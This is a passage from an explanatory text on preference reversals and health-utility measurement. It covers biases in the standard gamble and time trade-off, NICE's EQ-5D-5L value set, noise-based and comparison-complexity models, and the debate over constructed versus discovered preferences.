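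Duration also affects the values from the other two methods. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked people in the UK to value three osteoarthritis states, first as lasting ten years and then as lasting for the rest of their expected lives. The values tended to be lower for the second duration.

### Four biases

Economists traditionally explained the gap between the standard gamble and the time trade-off by how people value additional years of life. The time trade-off formula assumes that every year is worth the same, but many people care more about the next few years than about later ones.

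Suppose back pain has a true utility of 0.7 for the woman in the example, but the value she places on a period of life grows with the square root of its length. For her, 4.9 healthy years are worth 70 percent as much as ten, because √4.9 ÷ √10 is 0.7. She answers 4.9 years, so the formula gives 0.49 instead of 0.7. The standard gamble doesn't have this problem, because its periods of back pain and full health both last ten years.

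Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* that this explanation is incomplete. It implies that the standard gamble always matches people's preferences at least as well as the time trade-off does, but several studies had found that time trade-off values fit better. He adds three other biases to the explanation.

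Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble. People tend to treat probabilities below about 35 percent as larger than they are and those above it as smaller. Answers to the standard gamble are usually well above that point. In Bleichrodt's example, a person treats a 70 percent chance as if it were 55 percent. If she names 70 percent as her answer, the formula gives the health state a value of 0.70, although it is worth only 0.55 to her.

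Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, raises the values from both the time trade-off and the standard gamble. Bleichrodt derives only the direction of the effect, but a simple calculation shows how large it could be. If the woman swaps ten years of back pain for seven healthy years, she gains 0.3 in each of the seven years and loses three years worth 0.7 each. Both total 2.1, so the exchange is fair. If losses count double, she asks for about 8.2 healthy years instead. In the standard gamble, a 70 percent chance of gaining 0.3 balances a 30 percent chance of losing 0.7, but if losses count double, she needs about an 82 percent chance of the gain.

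This assumes that she treats living with back pain as her starting point. An interviewer could instead offer her seven healthy years and ask how many years with back pain would be as good. She would then be giving up health to gain time, and loss aversion would lower the time trade-off value.

The answer to a time trade-off is in years, so scale compatibility makes the woman more reluctant to give up years, which raises the value of the health state. The value rises even if the interviewer reverses the question, so an experimenter could use the reversed version to distinguish scale compatibility from loss aversion.

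The answer to a standard gamble is a probability, but the question contains three probabilities. A patient will demand a higher chance of success if she concentrates on the certainty of living with back pain or on the chance that the treatment kills her, and will accept a lower one if she concentrates on the chance of full health. The theory doesn't specify which probability matters most.

| | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
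|---|---|---|
| Valuing later years less | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Too high |

Most of the biases in the standard gamble push the value up, while those in the time trade-off push it both ways and may partly cancel out. This would explain why the standard gamble gives higher values and why the time trade-off can fit people's preferences better. Correcting only one bias can therefore make time trade-off values less accurate. If researchers adjust them only for people's preference for earlier years, they remove the downward bias and leave the two upward ones.

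Two later studies tried correcting several biases at once. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities*, corrected for all four in the answers of 45 healthy people who valued six states of rheumatoid arthritis. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured loss aversion, probability weighting and how people value additional years. Before they corrected for these, the standard gamble and time tradeoff gave significantly different values for three states of health. Afterward, the differences disappeared. This is good evidence that these biases are large enough to account for the gap, but the corrected values could still be wrong if both methods share another error.

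Bleichrodt's analysis doesn't cover the rating scale. People who rate several states at once may spread them across the whole scale to show which are better, as may have happened when students rated sales figures for their poems. This would lower the ratings of moderately bad states, but the explanation is an untested guess.

### When the order changes too

These biases could change every value without changing the ranking of states. A worse state would still get a lower probability and fewer healthy years. In other health experiments, the ranking itself reversed.

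Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals: Violations of Unidimensional Procedure Invariance*, asked Dutch students about health states so bad that some would rather spend less time in them. In one experiment, 37 of 61 high-school students preferred ten years with a migraine on five days a week to twenty years with it. The students also said how many healthy years would be as good as each option. Of the 37, 27 gave a higher number of healthy years for the twenty years with migraine, even though they had rejected that option.

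Across all the experiments, which also covered metastatic breast cancer, 79 of the 103 people who preferred the shorter life gave the longer one a higher value in the time trade-off. A change in weights can't explain this because the options differ only in length. If extra years with migraine make life worse, giving those years more weight makes the longer life look even worse.

Stalmeier and colleagues think people used a shortcut, deciding that a year with migraine was worth, say, 40 percent of a healthy year, and multiplying. Ten years with migraine would then equal four healthy years, and twenty would equal eight. One participant explained, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?" The method works for most illnesses but fails when people don't want the additional years.

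The experimenters showed the 27 students with reversed rankings that their answers conflicted. All of them recognised the inconsistency, but only four removed it, all by changing their numbers of healthy years. Nobody changed their choice between the two lives. Stalmeier and colleagues therefore trust the choices more, at least for states like these.

The count includes only people who said they preferred the shorter life. If some said so by mistake, their later answers would look like reversals. However, all but one of the women in the first breast-cancer experiment confirmed their preference at the end, and in another experiment people made the choice after the time trade-off and still reversed.

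Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades found a reversal that doesn't involve matching. They interviewed 300 Spanish adults about health states after a stroke. The participants first ranked and rated the states and death. They then chose between two treatments, each with a 75 percent chance of restoring normal health. If one treatment failed, the patient died, and if the other failed, the patient was left in one of the states.

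Someone who ranks a health state above death should choose a treatment that risks that state over one that risks death. Of the 150 people asked about a state in which the patient needs help with washing, eating or walking, 49 ranked it above death but chose the treatment that risked death, and only one did the opposite.

In a second experiment with 100 people, Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades also derived the ranking from choices, by asking people to pick the best state, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For the same state, 33 people reversed in the same direction and none in the other. They also asked people to choose between living in that state for certain and a treatment with a 99.9 percent chance of death and a 0.1 percent chance of normal health. Forty-two people chose the treatment, although they had ranked the state above death.

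One possible reason is that people expected to be bitterly disappointed if a treatment failed and left them disabled, but to feel nothing if they died. Another is that they thought it morally wrong to choose death outright but not to accept a risk of it. Some of the reversals may be careless mistakes, since only about half of those who reversed in the first experiment and had a second interview reversed again. But careless mistakes don't easily explain why nearly all the reversals went in the same direction.

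*Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) provides a closer parallel to the reversals with bets. In the study, 250 Spanish students compared treatments structured like P-bets and $-bets, but with health as the prize instead of money. One treatment offered a 95 percent chance of living in a fairly poor state, and another offered a 30 percent chance of living in a better one. If either failed, the patient died. Students chose between the treatments and also valued each by matching it with a gamble between full health and death.

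When people price bets for money, they usually favour the riskier option. But the students favoured the safer treatment more often when matching than when choosing. This difference fits scale compatibility, because the students answered in probabilities instead of amounts of money.

The interviewers inferred the matching probability from a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. For some students, they mixed the series for different treatments together to hide its purpose. In the last of three rounds, the 150 students who could see the purpose of the series made 54 reversals that favoured the safer treatment in matching and only one that favoured the riskier treatment. The 100 students for whom it was hidden made 15 and 6 respectively. The difference in group size explains only a small part of this gap.

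Reversals also occur with less extreme illnesses. Abellán and colleagues (2024) found reversal rates from 1.5 to 33 percent for states that health services routinely value, even when participants only had to give a ranking in both procedures. The preference for a shorter life seemed to affect states in the middle of the range more than the worst ones.

### From utility to funding

In April 2026, NICE raised its usual limit for a new treatment to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. Suppose it applies a limit of £30,000 to two treatments. A cure for back pain costs £90,000 and gives a patient ten years in full health instead of ten years with pain. A life-saving drug costs £210,000 and gives ten more years, all with the same back pain, to a patient who would otherwise die. The table uses the three invented utilities from earlier and does not discount later benefits.

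| Method | Utility of back pain | Cure: QALYs gained | Cure: cost per QALY | Drug: QALYs gained | Drug: cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.60 | 4.0 | £22,500 | 6.0 | £35,000 |
| Time trade-off | 0.70 | 3.0 | £30,000 | 7.0 | £30,000 |
| Standard gamble | 0.85 | 1.5 | £60,000 | 8.5 | £24,700 |

NICE would fund only the cure if it used the rating scale, only the drug if it used the standard gamble, and both if it used the time trade-off. A higher utility for back pain makes a cure less valuable but makes extra years lived with the pain more valuable. The choice of method therefore favours one group of patients over another, even though the same woman valued the same pain each time.

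### What health services use now

Many health services describe patients' health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels for each of these, which makes 3,125 possible health states. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states and use a statistical model to estimate the rest. The resulting list is called a value set.

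NICE has required the EQ-5D-5L and a new UK value set in its standard analyses for adults since 27 August 2026. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England* (2026), the values come from a composite time trade-off with 1,200 adults across the UK. This method begins with an ordinary time trade-off over ten years. If a person would rather die than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before it. Suppose the person then considers ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state to be as good as four healthy years alone. The ten years in the state offset the value of six healthy years, so the state's utility is −6 ÷ 10, or −0.6.

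Other countries combine this method with choices. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, Yusuf, Ardo and colleagues (2026) used the composite time trade-off and a discrete choice task, in which people say which of two states is better, and fitted one model to both sets of answers. Neither country's value set uses the standard gamble. The questionnaire itself still includes a rating scale, on which patients rate their own health that day from 0 to 100 (*Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, 2026).

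NICE argues that the new values better reflect what people in the UK now think about health, since the old ones relied on data from the early 1990s. The five-level questionnaire also picks up smaller changes in health than the old three-level version.

The change has consequences like those in the table. NICE reports that in an analysis it commissioned, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59 percent for medicines that improve life without lengthening it. With that increase, a medicine that had cost £25,000 per QALY would now cost almost £40,000. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* predicts that treatments that extend life will do better on average than those that improve its quality. The 59 percent doesn't measure the effect of the valuation task alone, because the questionnaire, the people surveyed and the statistical model also changed.

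The ABPI (2026), which represents drug companies, wants further measures if the new values prevent patients from getting new medicines. Its members have an obvious interest in this, but the new values do affect patients whose illnesses aren't fatal.

Researchers also disagree about whether to correct the composite time trade-off for its biases. Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade-off*, tried such a correction with 150 members of the public. They assumed that time trade-off values are too high overall. By Bleichrodt's reasoning, the direction of the overall bias depends on whether loss aversion and scale compatibility outweigh people's preference for earlier years.

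This preference may not be an error. Someone may sincerely value the next five years more than the five after that. But if a health service already discounts later benefits in its calculations, leaving the preference in the utilities would discount those benefits twice.

Researchers also don't know which bias matters most in each setting. Adults are less willing to give up years of life when deciding for a child than when deciding for themselves, and *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (2025) tested whether loss aversion explains the difference. It found no evidence that it does, but cites another study in which the difference disappeared after correcting for time preference.

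Pinto-Prades and colleagues suggest changing the interview instead, by hiding the series of choices through which the composite time trade-off reaches its answer. This might bring the values closer to those implied by people's direct choices. It would be especially useful for value sets like Nigeria's, which rely on the assumption that matching and choosing measure the same preferences. But the evidence so far comes from students matching probabilities, and it may not carry over to members of the public matching years of life.

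## Can stable preferences and noisy answers produce the reversals?

People with stable preferences can show a reversal if they make a mistake in one task, but any explanation based on mistakes has to account for how much more common the usual reversal is than the opposite one.

Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the P-bet, and that people give the wrong answer at a rate r when choosing and a rate s when pricing. Subtracting the share of opposite reversals from the share of usual ones gives

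usual − opposite = (2p − 1) × (s − r).

If the two error rates are equal, the usual and opposite reversals are equally common, whatever people prefer. If people make more mistakes when pricing than when choosing, and most of them prefer the P-bet, the usual reversal is more common than the opposite one. For example, if 80 percent prefer the P-bet, 5 percent of choices are wrong and 35 percent of price orderings are wrong, we expect 27 percent usual reversals and 9 percent opposite ones.

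Unequal error rates can't explain everything, though. As long as people are right more often than wrong, the bet that most people prefer should win a majority in both choosing and pricing. Yet the students who priced bets in the eye-tracking experiment by Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel mostly chose the P-bets but put higher prices on the $-bets. To explain a result like that, pricing errors have to be biased in a particular direction.

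### More room above than below

Graham Loomes and Ganna Pogrebna, in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a simple way stable preferences and noisy answers could produce reversals, which MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986. Someone who isn't sure what a bet is worth may name any price that isn't obviously wrong. That could be as much as $40 for a 25 percent chance of $40 (the $-bet), but no more than $12 for a 70 percent chance of $12. Neither price can fall below zero, so they have much more room to overprice the $-bet than to underprice it.

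The limits change if people answer in probabilities. Suppose they have to say what chance of winning $80 would be as good as each bet. The answer for the $-bet can't sensibly exceed 25 percent, but the answer for the P-bet can go up to 70 percent. This leaves more room to overvalue the P-bet, so MacCrimmon and Smith expected the opposite imbalance.

Butler and Loomes tested this in 2007, and Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, made a similar comparison with 60 people. The table shows how often people reversed for the pair of bets above. (Butler and Loomes used the same odds, with prizes twice as large in Australian dollars.)

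| | Valued in money: usual reversal | Valued in money: opposite | Valued in chances: usual reversal | Valued in chances: opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Loomes | 50% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Collins and James | 48% | 7% | 22% | 15% |

In both experiments, the strong imbalance disappeared when people gave their answers as chances. It clearly changed direction in the first experiment, but in the second it did so only for the largest prizes. For a pair that offered $42 and $70, the rate of usual reversals was 7 percent and the rate of opposite ones was 35 percent.

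Butler and Loomes also found some evidence that people's uncertainty about their own preferences varied as MacCrimmon and Smith had suggested. Their results are a problem for regret theory, in which people reverse because their preferences are circular. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* points out that the assumptions that let regret theory explain the usual reversal also imply that it should persist when people answer in chances.

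### Prices as random draws

Pavlo Blavatskyy turned the idea of noisy preferences into a precise model in 2009. People have stable preferences that obey expected utility theory, but they choose with some randomness. Each option has an advantage, which is the utility it offers beyond the best gamble that is no better than either option. The chance of choosing A over B is

φ(A's advantage) ÷ [φ(A's advantage) + φ(B's advantage)],

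where φ is a function that rises with the advantage. In the simplest version, φ leaves the advantages unchanged and utility is just the amount of money.

Suppose someone compares a 19 percent chance of $23.50 with a sure $10. The sure $10 leaves her $10 better off in the 81 percent of cases where the bet pays nothing, an advantage of 0.81 × $10 = $8.10. The bet leaves her $13.50 better off in the other 19 percent, an advantage of 0.19 × $13.50 = $2.57. Her probability of taking the bet is its share of the two advantages combined, 2.57 ÷ 10.67, or 24 percent.

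In Blavatskyy's model, her price for the bet is random too. The chance that she names more than $10 is the same 24 percent, and half of her prices are above $4.47, the bet's expected value. Because some prices are far above $4.47 and none can be below zero, her average price is $6.44. A 94 percent chance of $4.75 has the same expected value, but her price for it can't go above $4.75 and averages $4.12. So her average prices differ by more than $2, even though she is equally likely to choose either bet.

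The skew has much less effect on how often she reverses. In this example she prices the $-bet higher only about 53 percent of the time, because many of her prices for it are low, so the usual reversal would barely outnumber the opposite one.

Collins and James found the same weakness when they fitted the model to each person's answers. For bets valued in money, it predicted that 20.6 percent of answers would be usual reversals and 20.3 percent opposite ones. The actual figures were 45.0 and 2.7 percent. The model did much better when people valued bets in chances of a larger prize, predicting 15.6 and 16.5 percent when the actual figures were 15.7 and 16.0. Collins and James conclude that noise explains the reversals that remain when people answer in chances, and that answering in money adds the rest. However, they estimated the model partly from the same answers, so the close fit is weaker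 evidence than accurate predictions of new answers would be.

They also turned the usual selling task around by giving people cash and asking how high a chance of winning a prize they would need in exchange. The total rate of reversals fell from 48 to 27 percent. But for each pair of bets, this task allowed reversals in only one direction, so it can't show which direction was more common.

Two other results make it harder to conclude that answers in chances reveal people's true preferences. People contradicted themselves more often within the task that used cash and chances than within the pricing task, even though their answers in it matched their choices better. And people who seemed cautious in one task didn't tend to seem cautious in another. The correlations between their estimated attitudes to risk ranged from −0.16 to −0.03. People who answered erratically in one task did tend to do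 so in another, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.64. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that every task measures one stable attitude to risk plus some noise.

### Repeating the choices

Randomness can also make choices look circular when the underlying preferences are not. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who are equally likely to choose either bet and value both at the same sure amount. An experimenter offers each bet against a somewhat larger sum. Because people are more variable about the $-bet, they choose it over the money 27 percent of the time, but choose the P-bet only 7 percent of the time.

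In the circle that matches the usual reversal, a person takes the $-bet over the money, the money over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the $-bet. The probability of this is 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, or about 12.6 percent. The probability of the opposite circle is 0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5, or 2.6 percent. If 12 people showed the first pattern and 3 showed the second, a researcher using a standard statistical test would conclude that preferences run in a circle, even though everyone's underlying preferences are transitive.

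This weakens the evidence from the 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, in which most people who chose in a circle did so only in the direction that regret theory allows. But it doesn't fully explain their result. Similar noise would favour the opposite circle if the sure amount were smaller than the bets' value instead of larger. In the example from that experiment, the sure £4 was less than the expected value of either bet, though cautious people may have valued the bets at less than £4.

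Loomes and Pogrebna had 101 people make the same choices several times. The $-bet was a 30 percent chance of £40, and the P-bet was a 70 percent chance of £15. People chose between each bet and each of nine sure amounts from £4 to £12. They made each of these choices four times, with other questions in between. They also chose between the two bets eight times. The experimenters could then estimate the sure amount at which each person would choose a bet half the time, without asking anyone to name a price.

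People took the P-bet in 83 percent of the direct choices. The values estimated from their other choices gave the same ranking, with medians of a little over £9 for the P-bet and £7 for the $-bet. Only 10 of the 101 people had values that ranked the bets in the opposite order from their direct choices.

But when Loomes and Pogrebna asked people to value bets directly, using a payment scheme that rewards accurate prices, the same people showed a strong pattern of the usual reversals. They priced all the bets higher than their choices implied. This supports Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's 1990 finding that people overprice $-bets. It also answers one objection to that study, which was that its payment scheme used only the order of the prices, so participants had no incentive to state exact amounts.

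Random choice therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause. If noise causes the reversals, it must affect prices differently from choices.

### How large tradeoffs could distort prices

Cassidy Shubatt and Jeffrey Yang propose such a mechanism in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, first posted in 2024 and revised in October 2026. They suggest that people find options hard to compare when one is much better in some respects and much worse in others. For two gambles, they measure the ease of comparison by

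difference in expected utility ÷ total size of the advantages on both sides.

When one option is at least as good as the other in every respect, it has all the advantages, so the ratio is 1 and the comparison is as easy as possible.

If utility is again just the amount of money, each of the two bets in Blavatskyy's example is worth about 47 cents more than a sure $4. For the 94 percent chance of $4.75, the advantages are 71 cents for the bet and 24 cents for the sure $4, a total of 95 cents, so the ratio of the difference in value to the total is 0.49. For the 19 percent chance of $23.50, the advantages are $3.71 and $3.24, a total of $6.95, and the ratio is 0.07. The same difference in value is therefore much harder to see in the second comparison.

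In the model, a person has stable preferences but an unclear sense of which option she prefers. That sense is less reliable when the ratio is lower. When she chooses between two options, she picks the one she prefers more than half the time, but not always.

Pricing works differently because it involves many comparisons. Experimenters often use a price list, in which each row offers a choice between the bet and a different sure amount. The amounts run from zero up to the bet's prize, and the person's price is the amount at which she switches between the bet and the money. She knows how the sure amounts rank, but not exactly where the bet belongs among them. If she could learn nothing about the bet, her best guess would be the middle of the list. The less she can tell about the bet, the closer her price is to the middle, on average.

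In this illustration with invented numbers, a slightly cautious person values the $-bet at $4.00 and the P-bet at $4.45, so she tends to choose the P-bet. Each answer then moves 10 percent of the way towards the middle of its list. The lower half of the table shows the results if she values the same bets as chances of winning $24.

| | $-bet: 19% chance of $23.50 | P-bet: 94% chance of $4.75 |
|---|---|---|
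| True value in money | $4.00 | $4.45 |
| Middle of the price list | $11.75 | $2.38 |
| Price after the pull | $4.78 | $4.24 |
| True value as a chance of $24 | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| Middle of the list of chances | 9.5% | 47% |
| Answer after the pull | 17.7% | 23.2% |

Her prices reverse the order of the bets, but her answers in chances don't. Even a 5 percent pull would reverse the prices. In the model, the $-bet's price also moves further than the P-bet's, because the $-bet is harder to compare with money. The $-bet is easier to compare with a chance of $24, because the two are so similar.

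The same reasoning applies to delayed payments. A large sum in two years is hard to compare with money today, so its price moves up towards the middle of the list. A small sum next month is easier to compare, so its price changes little.

Shubatt and Yang simulated their model over a wide range of assumptions, and it never produced the opposite reversal for the options they planned to test. This suggests that the model, though flexible, can't explain every possible result. They also used existing data on nearly 10,000 choices between gambles to check whether their ratio predicts difficulty. When people faced the same choice twice, they changed their answer about 16 percent of the time for the easiest comparisons and almost 30 percent for the hardest. The ratio still predicted these changes after they accounted for how close in value the two gambles were.

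### Changing what people price in

Shubatt and Yang tested their account of the reversals in two experiments, one with 151 people and gambles, the other with 152 people and delayed payments. The gambles were the two in the table plus two more P-bets and two more $-bets. The delayed payments ranged from $8.25 in 30 days to $27 in 750 days. Everyone chose between pairs of options and also valued each option separately on a list. Half the lists, assigned at random, offered money now. The others offered chances of winning $24 for the gambles, or delays before receiving $27.50 for the delayed payments. Each person used only one kind of list, and some people received real payments based on their answers.

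People mostly chose the P-bets and the sooner payments. Those who valued the options in money put higher average values on the $-bets and the later payments, which is the usual reversal. Those who answered in chances or delays put higher average values on the P-bets and the sooner payments, so their group averages agreed with the choices.

The medians show much the same pattern. The median money value was higher for the $-bet in all nine pairings, although three of the differences could have been due to chance. For delayed payments, the median was higher for the later payment in seven of nine pairings. When values were given as chances or delays, all the medians agreed with the choices.

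People's answers in chances may still have been inaccurate, even though they agreed with their choices. The median for the P-bet was between 27 and 32 percentage points higher than for the $-bet, whereas someone who cared only about expected value would have answered about 19 percent for every bet. Either people were very cautious, or their answers for the P-bets had moved a long way towards the middle of the list. The model predicts this move towards the middle. If it is right, the new question replaces one distortion with another that happens to agree with people's choices.

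The researchers also asked people how uncertain they were about their valuations. The table compares the average uncertainty for the $-bets and the P-bets, and for the later and sooner payments.

| | Valued in money | Valued in chances or delays |
|---|---|---|
| $-bets compared with P-bets | 56% higher (p < 0.001) | 16% lower (p = 0.017) |
| Later compared with sooner payments | 10% higher (p = 0.178) | 32% lower (p < 0.001) |

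The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no true difference. All four differences are in the predicted direction, but the one for delayed payments valued in money could easily be due to chance. This is a gap in the evidence because, in the model, that difference in difficulty causes the reversals with delayed payments.

People who felt more uncertain also reversed more often. Among those who answered in money, the more uncertain half had a reversal rate 15.6 percentage points higher for gambles (p = 0.065) and 16.2 points higher for delayed payments (p = 0.042). These results are suggestive, but the groups were small and nobody assigned people to feel uncertain, so something else could explain the link. For example, people who pay little attention might both feel unsure and reverse more often.

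### The conflict with Blavatskyy's model

For the two bets in the example, Blavatskyy's model and Shubatt and Yang's use the same advantages to predict choices, but their price predictions differ. In Blavatskyy's model, a person's median price is the sum at which she would take the bet half the time. She can occasionally name a very high price, but if she usually chooses the P-bet, her median price for it must also be higher than for the other bet. In Shubatt and Yang's model, the median itself moves towards the middle of the list.

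Shubatt and Yang argue that their results rule out Blavatskyy's explanation, since most choices favoured the P-bets while the median prices favoured the $-bets. The test isn't quite direct, because Blavatskyy's claim is about the median of one person's prices, while the experiment measured medians across people with different preferences, each of whom valued a bet only once. Still, Collins and James fitted the model separately to each person and also found that it failed for prices in money.

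### Would scale compatibility predict the same results?

Shubatt and Yang argue against regret theory and Blavatskyy's model, but their main experiments don't separate their explanation from scale compatibility, because both predict the same four results. Under scale compatibility, features count for more when they are in the same units as the answer, so people who answer in money should favour large prizes, and people who answer in chances should favour good odds. With delayed payments, answers in money should favour the larger payment and answers in days should favour the sooner one.

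The two explanations do differ in another of Shubatt and Yang's experiments, with 302 people. Some stated the sure amount they considered as good as a given chance of a prize. They overvalued small chances and undervalued large ones, compared with the expected value. Others stated the chance of the prize they considered as good as a given sure amount. They looked more cautious than the first group when the chances were small and less cautious when the chances were large.

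A pull towards the middle predicts this crossover. The simple form of scale compatibility doesn't, because people who give more weight to the odds should demand better odds throughout, and so look more cautious whether the chances are large or small. The experimenters found a similar crossover with delayed payments. The crossovers are better evidence for the pull than the disappearance of the reversals is, although people might also drift towards the middle of a list out of habit, even when the comparison is easy.

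Other findings are harder to explain by a pull towards the middle. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overvalued all bets, but the value of a P-bet is usually above the middle of its range, so a pull should lower its price. People also reversed in the original experiments, where they named a price without seeing a list. The model can explain this only if people imagine a range from zero to the prize. Students predicting companies' market values also gave more weight to the figure in the same units as their prediction, although they weren't comparing anything with a list of prices. Scale compatibility therefore seems to be a real effect, even if a pull towards the middle also contributes to the reversals with bets.

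In the main experiments, the lists differed between the bets. In the example, the money list went up to $23.50 for the $-bet but only $4.75 for the P-bet, and the list of chances went up to 19 percent for the $-bet and 94 percent for the P-bet. Someone who ticked the middle of every list without thinking would have produced the same average results. An experimenter could separate the explanations better by keeping every answer in dollars and changing only the list. If the $-bet's list stopped at $6, its middle would be $3, below what many people think the bet is worth. A pull towards the middle would then lower the price, whereas scale compatibility gives no reason for the price to fall below the bet's value in choices.

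## Are preferences constructed by the question or measured with error?

In 1990 Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared views of preference to three baseball umpires. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the last says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic begins his 1995 article with the story and agrees with Tversky and Thaler that the research on reversals fits the last umpire best. On this view, a person has no value for an unfamiliar bet until someone asks her about it.

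### Four views of what the answers measure

In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when asked, rather than reading them off a "master list". They might adjust a starting number, for example, or go by the most important feature. The kind of question affects which method they use, so two questions can produce different rankings of the same options. He makes this claim about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as gambles, careers and surgery. Lichtenstein and Slovic later collected many of the original papers in a 2006 book with the same title.

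If the question constructs people's preferences, researchers who ask what people would pay to protect a wetland can't simply uncover an existing value. Slovic quotes a 1993 article in which he, Gregory and Lichtenstein said that survey designers should work like architects, helping to build a defensible value, and not like archaeologists.

Charles Plott took the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them at first. With enough practice and good enough incentives, they learn which answers suit them best. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), Sugden recounts Kahneman's objection that Plott used psychology only to explain mistakes. Kahneman pointed out that people overestimate distances in fog because they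 use blur as a cue for distance. The mistake shows how they judge distance in general, including when they get it right.

Other researchers accept that people have stable preferences but think some procedures measure them badly. O'Donoghue and colleagues cite economists who treat direct choices as the gold standard and so conclude that price lists must give biased results.

Preferences may also exist only as a range. Someone might be sure that a bet is worth between $3 and $7 to her but have no opinion about where in that range its value lies. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested that people have many goals they can't reduce to a single measure, so they may be unable to rank some options.

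These views lead to different predictions:

| View | Repeating the task | Feedback | Changing the units of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Answers may settle, but prices and choices needn't agree | May teach people a new way to answer | Can change the ranking even after practice |
| Discovered | Reversals fade | Helps people find their preferences | Matters only until people have practised |
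| Badly measured | Random errors average out, but bias remains | Helps only if it exposes the bias | Changes the ranking if some units cause bias |
| A range | Answers keep varying within the range | May narrow the answers without making them more accurate | Changes how far answers can stray, so reversals may change direction |

The usual reversals mostly disappear when people answer in chances instead of money, but every view in the table allows for this if the participants are beginners, so these experiments don't settle the question. Experiments in which participants get practice are more informative.

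### Does practice remove the reversals?

In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) had 175 students trade bets in groups of five or seven. The $-bet was a 19 percent chance of £18, and the P-bet an 81 percent chance of £4. In the selling auctions, each student named the lowest price she would accept. The median became the market price, and everyone who had asked for less sold at that price. Each auction was run six times, and after each round the students learned the price and whether they had sold. The buying auctions worked the same way in reverse. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

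| | Usual reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 | 10 |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The total number of reversals didn't fall in either kind of auction, although the selling reversals became less lopsided. The students did learn something, because the average gap between their selling and buying prices for the $-bet fell from £1.46 to 53 pence.

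Mispricing a bet in an auction affects the outcome only when the market price falls between the student's price and what the bet is worth to her. If a bet is worth £3 to her and she asks £4, she misses a sale she would have wanted when the market price is £3.50. When it is £2.50, she is right to keep the bet and has no reason to change her asking price. Loomes and colleagues therefore looked separately at students whose prices for both bets were within 50 pence of the market price. In round 6, these students still made 17 usual reversals and 5 opposite ones when selling, and 13 usual and 3 opposite when buying.

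The students chose between the bets only once, so the experiment can't show whether practice would have changed their choices. Loomes and colleagues doubt it would have helped. In other experiments people became more cautious as they made more choices, which would make the usual reversal more common.

Some earlier experiments with repeated markets reduced reversals, but people may have been copying the market price. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call this "shaping" in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*. In some of these markets, the second-lowest asking price became the market price. If five people ask £3, £4, £6, £7 and £9 for a $-bet, the market price is £4. Anyone who asked for more than £4 and takes the market price as a hint about the bet's value will probably ask for less next time. Reversals would then decrease even though nobody had discovered a preference.

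The discovery hypothesis also predicts that people will stop changing their answers once their prices agree with their choices. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies*, found that some market experience removed the usual reversal, but more produced the opposite one. They found that people lowered their bids after bad outcomes, with little sign that they followed market prices. A $-bet usually loses, so this habit could keep lowering its price even after the price matched people's choices.

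Money pumps have worked better. Loomes and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had lost money to a money pump became more consistent about new bets, including imaginary bets with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did this mostly by putting lower values on the $-bets. But explaining money pumps with imaginary examples had similar effects. The participants may have discovered their preferences, or may have learned a rule about keeping their prices in line with their choices.

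Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) note in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory* that the discovery hypothesis appears to protect expected utility theory from contrary evidence. A defender of the hypothesis can always say that people needed more practice or better incentives. Sugden reports that he and his colleagues often found violations of the theory even after repeated practice for real money.

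### Asking people which answer they stand by

In a 2015 email exchange that Sugden published, Kahneman suggested that people can sometimes tell which of two conflicting answers reflects what they want. In his example, someone arrives at a theatre and finds she has lost either her ticket or cash equal to its price. People asked first about the lost ticket often said they wouldn't buy another, but changed their minds after considering the lost cash. People asked first about the cash said both times that they would buy a ticket.

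Kahneman concluded that people trusted their answer about the cash more. But when people gave conflicting answers to a problem about saving or losing lives, they didn't know which answer to keep. He therefore thought people have true preferences about some things but not others.

These were informal observations, and Sugden doubts that people have stable opinions about which answers express their true selves. The migraine experiment is somewhat better evidence of the same kind, because the few students who removed the conflict between their answers all kept their choices.

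### One person with noisy answers

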